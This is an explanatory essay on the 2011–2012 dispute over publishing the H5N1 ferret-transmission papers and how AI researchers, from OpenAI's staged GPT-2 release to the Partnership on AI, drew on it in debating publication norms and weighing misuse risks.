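# The 2011–2012 H5N1 Publication Dispute and Its Lessons for Publishing AI Research

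## How the board recommended redacting the two H5N1 papers and then reversed itself

In the autumn of 2011 two research groups submitted papers showing that H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, could become able to spread through the air between mammals. A US advisory board feared that somebody might use the papers to cause a pandemic, so it recommended that the journals print the conclusions but redact the details others would need to repeat the work. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing the data and methods of both, and the papers came out in May and June. The dispute later became a reference point for people working on AI publication norms, which are the research community's shared expectations about what to publish, when, in what form and to whom.

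### The virus, the two papers and the board

H5N1 circulates in birds, seldom infects people, and does not pass easily from person to person. But about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it by early 2012 had died, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) report reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Official Statements* (2013). Health officials worried that the virus might evolve to spread between people while staying that deadly, and before 2011 nobody knew whether it could. Researchers study such questions in ferrets because flu in ferrets resembles human flu in some respects, but a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people.

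Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam produced a modified H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, and submitted its paper to *Science*. A group led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu virus, and submitted its paper to *Nature*. Kawaoka's hybrid killed none of the ferrets, but accounts differed on how lethal Fouchier's virus was, as CIDRAP News reported in *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Experiments like these, which give an organism a new or stronger property, are called gain-of-function research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had funded both projects.

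The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which reviewed the two papers, grew out of the anthrax attacks of October 2001, when someone mailed letters containing spores to several American public figures. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (2012), a reprinted *Nature* feature and the fullest inside account of the affair, traces the board's origins. Congress asked the National Academies how to handle biological research that could help attackers as well as doctors. In 2004, a committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve close scrutiny and proposed a standing national board. The NSABB began work in 2005. It advises on dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate research whose results someone could readily misuse to do serious harm.

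The NSABB can only give advice, which goes to the director of NIH and to the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), the department that oversees NIH. In this case HHS passed the advice to the scientists and editors as a request. NIH had funded the flu experiments and also manages the board that judged them. Before H5N1, the board had never recommended holding anything back. In 2005 it reviewed two papers on recreating the 1918 pandemic virus and recommended publishing them in full.

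### The recommendation to redact

Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, on the arms-control website The Trench, recounts the alarmed press articles that followed, some of which recalled the 1918 pandemic. Both groups submitted their papers in October, according to NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012). Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who represented the public on the NSABB, writes in *H5N1: a cautionary tale* (2014) that White House national security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to HHS, which then asked the board for advice.

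Eight board members received copies on 12 October, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined the review. According to Scientific American, the board decided to recommend redaction on 21 November, after five and a half weeks, hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made the recommendation public on 20 December. HHS had accepted the advice and passed it on as "non-binding". The board advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that could enable someone to repeat the experiments. The government would work out a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them.

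The board's members gave their reasons in *Science* on 31 January 2012, in an article that the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council also reprint. They thought the basic finding was valuable because it let the world prepare for a virus that might arise naturally. But they feared the methods might help someone with harmful intent build a flu virus able to cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They rated the potential harm as "of unusually high magnitude", judged that it outweighed the benefit of full publication, and unanimously recommended publishing both papers without the experimental details. They acknowledged that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before, and that the precedent might itself do harm.

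Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board, told CIDRAP News in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) that the redacted details would eventually get out, as those of nuclear bombs had. He hoped to delay their spread so that work on vaccines and drugs could get ahead of any attacker. Keim also conceded that the board did not know how dangerous the results were, only that "they're going in a direction that's very dangerous". Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the board, stressed that redacted details could be released later but published ones could not be taken back.

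Fouchier's group "grudgingly agreed", in a colleague's words, and sent *Science* a revised version before the announcement. The editors of both journals were more guarded. Bruce Alberts of *Science* said the journal's response would depend heavily on a written government plan for getting the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. The recommendation therefore depended on controlled access, meaning release only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked, but there was no system for doing this.

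### The research pause and the Geneva meeting

Thirty-nine flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on 20 January 2012. It covered experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and any further work with the viruses that already did. In their letter, which *Science* and *Nature* both printed, the researchers did not promise to postpone the papers, as CIDRAP News pointed out in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). Their stated purpose was to give governments and scientists time to talk. Fouchier admitted that another motive was fear that a government would stop such research.

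Discussions began at a WHO meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. Twenty-two people took part, including the two lead scientists, editors from both journals, officials from the funding institute, Keim, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both papers in full and in redacted form. According to the WHO report, some participants observed that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. Nobody had a practical way to send the details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given the urgency of the public-health need. It preferred full publication after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety, and it asked for the research pause to continue in the meantime.

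Two people at the meeting, Keim and Anthony Fauci, did not back full publication, CIDRAP News reported in *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). Fauci directed the NIH institute that had funded the work. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant who was not at the meeting, objected that how safe is safe enough is a question of values and should not be left to experts "who have a horse in the race".

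WHO also had a stake in the dispute. In 2011, after years of hard negotiation, its member states had adopted a framework under which countries share flu viruses and receive benefits such as research results in return. On 30 December, WHO had warned that the new research must not undermine this framework. According to Ehrlich, countries that had supplied virus samples feared a precedent for withholding the results from them.

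On 29 February Fauci announced that the government would ask the NSABB to look again.

### The votes of March 2012

The board met in closed session on the NIH campus on 29 and 30 March. It reviewed the revised manuscripts and unpublished epidemiological information, received a classified security briefing, and heard from both scientists in person. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. On Fouchier's, they voted 12 to 6 in favour of communicating the data, methods and conclusions, "but not as currently written". The majority called for Fouchier to make several scientific clarifications first and to keep out of the paper certain additional information that would help someone construct a virus both highly pathogenic (able to cause severe disease) and transmissible through the air between mammals.

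In a short statement after the meeting, NSABB (2012) said that the papers still raised dual-use concerns, but that additional information since December had altered its "risk/benefit calculation". In its longer report, the board explained that the majority now believed the changes described in the papers did not produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne between ferrets, and that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. New evidence about how the virus was evolving in the field also suggested that knowing these changes could help with surveillance and the choice of vaccines. The majority also feared that redaction would make the United States look as if it were hiding health information from the countries most at risk, and would damage the cooperation that pandemic preparedness depends on.

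The clarification about ferrets mattered most for Fouchier's paper. Early reports had described the virus as both lethal and easily caught. According to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), Alberts now said that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died. It had killed ferrets only when researchers put extremely high doses directly into their airways.

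The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's virus appeared to be just as pathogenic as the H5N1 strain it came from, which kills people in nature, so they considered the paper "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along different paths from the laboratory ones and the existing surveillance network could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it had spread.

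It is hard to say who was right about the virus. According to the WHO report, neither study was designed to establish how pathogenic or transmissible the modified viruses were. The majority relied on the ferret results, while the minority relied on what was known about the parent strain, and the experiments in the two papers could not show which side was right. Keim said later that even the 12 who voted to publish were uneasy about this.

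### The Dutch licence and publication

Three weeks after the meeting, the HHS secretary and NIH director Francis Collins accepted the recommendations. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) cited the clarified manuscripts, the views of flu experts, "as yet unpublished epidemiologic data" and security information. Kawaoka's paper then needed no further official approval, and *Nature* published it on 2 May.

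Fouchier also faced a legal obstacle. The Dutch government held that European export controls, written to stop the spread of weapons, applied to sending his manuscript to an American journal. The rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier maintained that his work was fundamental. He first said he would submit the paper without a licence, an offence punishable by up to six years in prison, but then applied under protest. The minister for foreign trade, Henk Bleker, granted the licence on 27 April. CIDRAP News reported in *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) that his grounds included the NSABB's advice and the American decision to follow it. *Science* published the paper on 22 June.

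The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court, but a district court sided with the government in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because the centre already had its licence and so had nothing to appeal against. According to The Trench, this left open whether the state may demand a licence for a scientific paper. Although the board could only advise, a trade ministry that hardly figured in the public debate had the power to stop one of the papers.

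### Osterholm's complaint and the reply

Osterholm voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, and somebody leaked the letter. CIDRAP News, which belongs to the research centre Osterholm directs, summarised it in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Osterholm charged that officials had designed the agenda and the list of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought they had wanted a way out of a dilemma more than a careful weighing of risk and benefit, but he did not allege a sinister motive.

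Osterholm objected that the experts who told the board how hard the experiments would be to repeat worked in the same field as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the decision would affect them too. He added that nobody from front-line surveillance was there to test the claim that the data would help surveillance. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, and said it did not consider careless or rogue scientists who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. Fouchier had also told the meeting about another unpublished result that would raise the same problem, so in Osterholm's view the board had only "kicked the can down the road".

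Patterson replied point by point in a letter on 25 April (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). Patterson wrote that the board's task was to assess the revised manuscripts, not to reconsider its verdict on the originals. NIH had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and had no record of any comment from Osterholm. According to Patterson, the board's members were experts chosen for their impartiality, and many of them had found the security briefing thorough. Patterson added that a Department of Agriculture official and a senior WHO official had covered surveillance, and that Osterholm had presented some of the views he had called missing.

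This reply answers only part of the complaint. Osterholm had a fair chance to object to the agenda beforehand and, according to NIH, did not. He said he had proposed other experts, but Patterson said NIH received no names. However, an impartial board can still hear from partial speakers, and a senior official in Geneva is not a front-line surveillance worker. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who, like Osterholm, voted against Fouchier's paper, also said that the process felt unbalanced and that there had been too little time to assess new data that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

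### New facts and a narrower choice

New facts explain part of the reversal. In the January article, the board's members wrote that one of the viruses spread between mammals "with maintenance of high pathogenicity". By the end of March, two thirds of those voting no longer believed that any virus in the papers both spread between mammals and remained highly pathogenic. The danger lay in that combination, and the clarification about the ferrets is the obvious reason they changed their minds.

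The same sentence makes the unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper harder to explain. If only one virus had kept its full pathogenicity, the members apparently knew in January that Kawaoka's hybrid was milder, and they still wanted both papers redacted. Its mildness cannot have been new information when they reversed themselves. The new evidence on surveillance may have changed their minds, and Kawaoka himself credited a better explanation of the public-health implications.

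A simpler possible explanation is that the options had changed. Collins told the March meeting that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly. According to Scientific American, members came to believe that redaction was no longer possible and that each paper had to be published in full or not at all. The board's official report is less categorical, and its written instructions still allowed it to say how much to communicate. But a member who liked redaction best, full publication second and suppression least would have voted to redact in November and to publish in March without learning anything new about the virus. A member who put suppression second would have voted to redact in November and joined the six in March. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access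 for these papers, which fits this account well.

The board's test may also have changed. In January the members asked whether the harm of publishing exceeded the benefit. In March the board favoured open communication unless the information could be directly misused to pose a significant and near-term risk, or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. The board said it was using the framework it had developed years earlier, so the difference may be only in wording. Still, a paper that might help a capable attacker in five years could fail the January test and pass the March one.

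The board was under a lot of pressure from flu researchers, WHO and a government that, in Keim's words, "couldn't figure out how to do" redaction. No member has said that pressure decided their vote, and Keim would not say how he had voted. Many members held NIH grants. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, said he would be lying to deny that the thought of biting the hand that fed him had crossed his mind, but that he had followed his conscience in the end. Fauci called the idea that the institute would punish a vote "preposterous". Outsiders cannot check how far the evidence alone would have persuaded the board, because the security briefing was classified, the field data were unpublished at the time and the discussion was closed.

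## How AI researchers used the H5N1 case, from GPT-2 to the Partnership on AI

The argument over withholding AI research became public in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it in full. Like the flu board, OpenAI feared that legitimate research would help people do harm, and tried to publish the findings while withholding what others would need to reproduce them. But the people who argued about GPT-2 took most of their ideas from computer security. A few works from 2020 and 2021 explicitly refer to the H5N1 dispute, above all those of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil-society groups.

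### What OpenAI withheld in February 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text taken from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and anyone who has a model's weights can run it. Given an opening sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue with a page or more of coherent prose, though a good result usually took a few tries.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, dated 14 February 2019, announced GPT-2. The company released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but held back the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. It worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts and spam. After training the model further on Amazon reviews, for instance, OpenAI's researchers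 could generate new reviews with any star rating they chose.

OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. Paul Keim had hoped for a similar delay when the NSABB recommended redaction. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

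In the announcement, OpenAI promised another public discussion in six months but did not promise to release further models. It introduced staged release in a May update, which means publishing a series of models from weakest to strongest, with time between them to watch for misuse.

### The later stages and the evidence behind them

OpenAI released a model with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (Its early posts give slightly lower figures for the three smaller models.)

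OpenAI based the May decision mostly on judgement. It considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human help the model needed, and how soon others would publish something similar. It concluded that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter one. It also gave the two larger models to selected partners who were studying misuse, and published about 250,000 text samples from each size so that anyone could research ways to tell machine writing from human writing.

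In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported some measurements and described agreements with four research institutions, each studying a different question. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's output. In one group, 72 per cent of readers judged its news articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects a human and a model working together. OpenAI said that results like these made it more cautious about releasing models, but it still released the 774-million-parameter model.

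Detecting machine-written text was harder than OpenAI had hoped. The company estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time, while existing methods had accuracy rates in the low to mid 90s. The gap matters because people write most of the text online. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine writing, and one post in a hundred comes from a machine. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so people would have written most of the posts it flagged.

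OpenAI published the full model in November with a longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). A simple detector's accuracy on unfiltered output fell from 88 per cent for the smallest model to 74 per cent for the largest. Along with the model, OpenAI released a better detector, which caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes a second Cornell survey, in which people scored the credibility of the models' writing out of ten. The full model got 6.91, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 355-million model 6.07. OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million model.

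A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism. OpenAI looked for actual misuse and found people discussing it, but no sign that anyone had written code for it or carried it out.

This evidence supports the November decision only weakly. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat, and a competent propagandist would have had good reason to avoid detection. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable, so seeing little misuse of the smaller models over the summer was weak evidence that the largest would be safe to release. The credibility scores have a different weakness. If a developer compares each model only with the previous one, each increase in credibility can look small even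 as the total increase keeps growing.

By then, withholding the full GPT-2 model would have offered less protection, because other groups had released larger language models since August. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### Replication and imitation

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a full-size model. Within days, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists who had studied together at Brown University, put online a 1.5-billion-parameter version they had trained themselves. Their release, rather than a decision by OpenAI, ended the delay at the largest size after about six months.

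Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built a full-size version and planned to publish it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019), he decided against it to help establish norms for responsible release. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who had commented on a draft of OpenAI's February announcement, names several organisations that also restricted their releases. The company Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large version of GROVER, a model that writes fake news articles, partly because of OpenAI's argument. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that models of that size were already public.

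Voluntary restraint of this kind worked for some months among people who were paying attention to one another, until two people who disagreed ended it. Leaks are another danger. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. OpenAI released GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, differently in 2020. As it later told a US government agency, it let developers use the model through an interface on its own servers, which was also its first commercial product.

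### Critics and supporters

Many AI researchers felt that OpenAI's strategy damaged academic openness and made the work harder to replicate and verify, according to CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology. Some critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI".

AI researchers have practical reasons for openness as well as sentimental ones. Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based partly on 42 interviews with AI researchers, explains that the best description of a model is the model itself. Other scientists download it to check that it performs as its makers claim and to build on it. But the model is also a working machine that anyone can put to other uses. Shevlane describes AI systems as travelling the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity",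 because people at first treat them as scientific knowledge.

Supporters thought the field needed to start developing norms. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been easier to make, that people had never relied more on social media for the truth, and that AI could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how others might misuse their models. CSET found that people working on AI policy were largely positive about the attempt to develop norms, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky. The need for norms is a better defence than the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous, because the nine months produced little evidence of danger.

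Crootof took up a more lasting worry, that a company might overstate a system's risks to keep commercially valuable work secret. She calls this the pretext problem. Her answer is that a company withholding a model can still explain what the model does and why it is withholding it, so that outsiders can judge the reasons and ridicule bad ones. This helps, but outsiders who cannot run the model have to take the company's word for much of what they are judging. GPT-2 is a poor example of pretext, since OpenAI eventually released the full model. OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to keep GPT-3's weights, and it is much harder for outsiders to tell which was decisive.

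### A debate borrowed from computer security

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe found in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that the discussion of AI publication had taken its concepts, and some of its conclusions, from older debates about disclosing software flaws. The language used in 2019 supports their finding. OpenAI called the February release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a software maker privately about a flaw and allowing time for a repair before publishing it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a response on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, argued for release. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the maker has had time to fix it.

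The Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner in early March 2019 to try out reviewing research before publication. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how the guests played the review panel of an imaginary company that had made a breakthrough, for example in generating video or in finding software vulnerabilities automatically. The panel had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model. Participants doubted that one organisation could keep a result from the world for more than a few months or years, because other laboratories would reach it too. They thought it more useful to ask what defences people could build during a delay and how much warning the defenders would need. Several also said that news might leak before an organisation was ready.

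Leibowicz and colleagues discuss responsible disclosure at length but mention no precedent from the life sciences. They concede that the comparison with software bugs is inexact, since few bugs are as widespread and structural as the arrival of synthetic video. They also report an informal survey of 20 AI researchers, who split into three camps. One held that openness was still best in almost all cases, another that review before publication might be useful, and the third that researchers should share risky work within trusted groups. The respondents agreed, however, that any limits on publication should follow common rules instead of being left to each organisation.

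OpenAI's February announcement has one sentence naming biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with long-running debates about responsible publication. Crootof also says in a single sentence that AI researchers could learn from norms in nuclear research, the life sciences and cryptography, but does not discuss any case. OpenAI's November report, where a precedent would have been most useful, does not cite H5N1 or any other biosecurity dispute. The closest it comes is mentioning how genomics researchers share data, as a possible model for deciding who gets access to an AI system. OpenAI's documents therefore give no sign that it had studied the flu papers when it designed the best-known experiment in withholding AI research.

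The computer-security model also fits AI badly in one important way, because it relies on software usually having a maker who can repair it. On the web page for its project on publication norms, Partnership on AI asks whom a researcher should warn about a new method for making realistic fake video, when the weakness it exploits is in human eyesight. The researcher could warn people who work on detection, but anyone can claim to be one of them, and checking such claims takes effort and invites accusations of gatekeeping. The American government had a similar problem in 2012, when it could not work out how to give the redacted flu methods only to the right scientists.

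### Where H5N1 enters the discussion

In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) ask whether a conference should have accepted a paper that predicted prison sentences from Chinese court records, and who should have decided. For comparison they turn to Ron Fouchier's flu research, which they call informative for publication practices in their own field, natural language processing. They recount the ferret experiments and the Dutch export licence but do not mention the NSABB.

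They conclude that the law settled who made the decision in Fouchier's case but left open whose values should count and who should assess the risk. They acknowledge that algorithms are unlikely to spread like viruses or to kill. They discuss GPT-2 separately, as an example of dual use, and say the backlash against OpenAI pushed the company to release the model in stages. They praise OpenAI's study of the consequences but note that it was voluntary and that many institutions could not afford to do the same.

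The Partnership on AI gave the case more sustained attention. OpenAI had begun working with it on publication norms in 2019, and the project looked at several fields that handle dangerous knowledge. The project's web page has one sentence on H5N1, which says that *Nature* considered redacting parts of a paper on avian flu in 2012. The same passage mentions a 2018 paper on synthesising horsepox, which a journal published although microbiologists feared it could help someone recreate smallpox. The Partnership on AI took this as a sign that biologists had not settled the question of what to publish either.

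On 8 December 2020, the Partnership on AI published a post devoted to the dispute, *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets*. In February 2021, it published a companion piece on computer security, *What Responsible AI Can Learn From the Race to Fix Meltdown*, whose title refers to a flaw in computer processors.

### The white paper of May 2021

The project's main product was Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which makes six recommendations. Individual researchers should disclose more in their papers, including the likely consequences of the work and the computing power it took, and should make it normal to discuss those consequences. Research leaders should review the consequences earlier, while a project can still be changed, and should commend researchers who point out harms. Conferences and journals should have reviewers judge how seriously authors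 have engaged with the consequences, and should set up a separate process, with experts from several disciplines, for papers that may be too risky to publish as they stand.

The Partnership on AI wanted peer reviewers to reward a thorough discussion of risks and leave someone else to judge the danger. If reviewers rejected papers because of the risks they described, authors would learn to describe fewer. The Partnership listed redaction, staged release and giving code only to vetted people as ways to publish a dangerous paper in some form, and said that such measures should be rare.

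Partnership on AI's white paper discusses the NSABB under further work, not among its six recommendations. Partnership on AI encouraged the field to explore whether a similar advisory body might suit AI, and how it would need to differ. It hoped that AI would not wait for "an equivalent trigger event" to the attacks of 2001. The white paper also notes two limits. The NSABB is an American body, so a global field would need counterparts elsewhere. And because the board reversed itself, nobody knows whether the scientists and journals would have obeyed its original recommendation.

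The first of these limits is valid, and the Dutch licence would have illustrated it. The doubt about obedience is also fair, but it leaves out the more serious difficulty. Fouchier's group had agreed to redact its paper, but the editors held back because there was no plan for controlled access. Even with complete obedience, an AI board could fail in the same way if nobody had arranged to vet the people seeking access.

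GPT-2 led others to the idea of an outside body. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. Developers normally make that choice, so an auditor who publishes something unflattering may fear losing access next time. The board is meant to remove that fear. Its job would be narrower than that of the NSABB, which was to advise on whether to publish at all.

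In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023), Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis proposed applying the framework for dual-use research of concern, the NSABB's central category, to language models. Officials had designed the framework for the life sciences, and the proposal included rewriting its criteria. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledged that the framework had shown both advantages and drawbacks in biology. They thought part of its value was political, because it could make society more aware of what generative AI could do.

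## Judging whether publication would do more harm than good

The flu board and OpenAI both had to judge whether publication would help attackers more than defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks this judgement into smaller questions that apply to any field. The paper considers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, so research that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

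### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In assessing how publication could help attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first consider counterfactual possession, the chance that attackers would get the knowledge even if it were not published. If they would probably discover it themselves or learn it from one another, publication adds little harm. The harm also depends on attackers' ability to absorb and apply what is published. They are less able to do so if they don't follow research, or if the publication contains only one piece of what they need. Attackers can also use some defensive knowledge, for instance by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

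Defenders, too, gain only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. But their gain also depends on how many more people would start working on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how much it would cost to spread.

Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Publishing a flaw in physical locks helps them less. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker against a nuclear attack.

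Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that attackers of middling ability gain most from publication, because the least capable cannot use the knowledge and the most capable could have discovered it themselves. The width of this "Goldilocks zone" depends on what the researchers release. A deep scientific insight helps even very capable attackers, who might never have reached it on their own. Code helps less skilled attackers, since experts could write it from the paper. Model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

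*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues similarly that the risk of sharing easily discovered facts depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are a few sophisticated groups, scientists can share these facts widely, because the groups probably know them already. But if the attackers are numerous and unskilled, sharing even an easy discovery may help many who could not have made it alone.

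Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude one common argument, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise every group could excuse itself by pointing to the others, and all of them would publish. This is a sensible rule for a field setting norms, but a group cannot use it to predict what its own restraint will achieve. For example, OpenAI held back the full GPT-2, but two graduates published their own version.

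They also rule out the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. This exclusion is harder to defend, since work that is already published can't be withdrawn by adopting a norm. Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, judge information by how much it adds to the capacity for harm that widely available information already provides.

### The H5N1 papers and GPT-2 side by side

The table applies the framework's questions to both cases. Its last row covers the size of the harm, which Shevlane and Dafoe treat as a multiplier on everything else.

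| Question | The H5N1 papers | GPT-2's full weights |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it without publication? | Two expert laboratories reached similar results independently, but few attackers have such expertise | More than five groups replicated the model within six months, but many attackers lacked the money or skill |
| Could attackers use it? | Only with a suitable laboratory and rare skill | At once, with a suitable computer |
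| Would defenders have it anyway? | Probably not, as earlier ferret experiments had failed to find it | Large technology companies could train their own |
| Would more people work on a defence? | Some, in addition to an existing worldwide surveillance network | Yes, since outside researchers could study detection |
| Does a defence exist? | Vaccines and antiviral drugs, but a matched vaccine takes months | Detectors, but they make too many mistakes to be used alone |
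| What would it cost to spread? | A great deal, since countries must make and distribute a vaccine | Little for a detector on one website, a great deal for changing what readers trust |
| How bad is the worst plausible harm? | A pandemic | Large amounts of spam, fake reviews and propaganda |

For the H5N1 papers, the attackers in the Goldilocks zone would be people with a good laboratory who could not have done the original research. The success of two laboratories shows that leading flu scientists could find the knowledge, but not that a terrorist group could. People disagree about how rare the necessary skill is. In *The Irrationality of GOF Avian Influenza Virus Research* (2014), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson argued that many laboratories could readily repeat the work. For GPT-2's weights, the zone was much wider, but each attacker stood to gain much less.

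Two people could agree on all of these answers and still disagree about publishing. Someone who thinks the flu papers made a pandemic even slightly more likely may reasonably worry more about that than about the near certainty that somebody would use GPT-2 for spam. Shevlane and Dafoe offer no way to put numbers on the rows.

Withholding virology research also does a kind of harm that withholding GPT-2 did not. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the "bad actors" in the H5N1 case, because secrecy helps the natural virus by keeping knowledge from those who monitor it, even though publishing that knowledge helps people who would misuse it. Language models do not evolve in the wild, so delaying the release of one does not leave people exposed to a natural version of the same threat.

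Secrecy can also hide mistakes. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely limited who could work on a treatment. Other laboratories eventually received the strain and found that existing antitoxins did work, a discovery that withholding the sequence had delayed.

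### Whether the H5N1 papers proved useful

When the second paper appeared in June 2012, Scientific American's *Deadly Pandemic Bird Flu Details Finally Are Made Public* reported that supporters expected publication to help monitors look for the dangerous genetic changes in wild viruses and to give vaccine makers a head start. Scientific American's *Caution Urged for Mutant H5N1 Avian Flu Work* quotes the veterinary virologist Ilaria Capua, who doubted that anyone could catch such a change in time to stop a pandemic: "Not with the surveillance we have now." A public database then held partial sequences from only 24 H5N1 viruses found in pigs. Fouchier replied that many countries collected more data than they deposited there.

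The best-documented benefit came from Cambodia, where 26 people caught H5N1 in 2013. Davis, Chen and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described the response the following year in *Use of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N1) Gain-Of-Function Studies*. Researchers searching public databases had noticed that viruses from several patients carried changes that experiments had linked to spread between mammals. The CDC sent three experts to investigate, and they concluded that the changes had probably arisen inside the patients and had not passed to anyone else.

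The flu laboratories that advise WHO then developed a candidate vaccine virus, the starting material for a vaccine, from one of the Cambodian strains. Nobody manufactured a stockpile, but Davis and colleagues estimate that having the candidate ready would save at least a month. Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues (2014), in *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments*, write that the laboratories would have had no reason to choose that strain without such experiments. They also report that the rise in cases and changes in the virus had already prompted a proposal for a vaccine against the wider group. The experiments therefore affected which strain the laboratories chose and how soon they worked on it.

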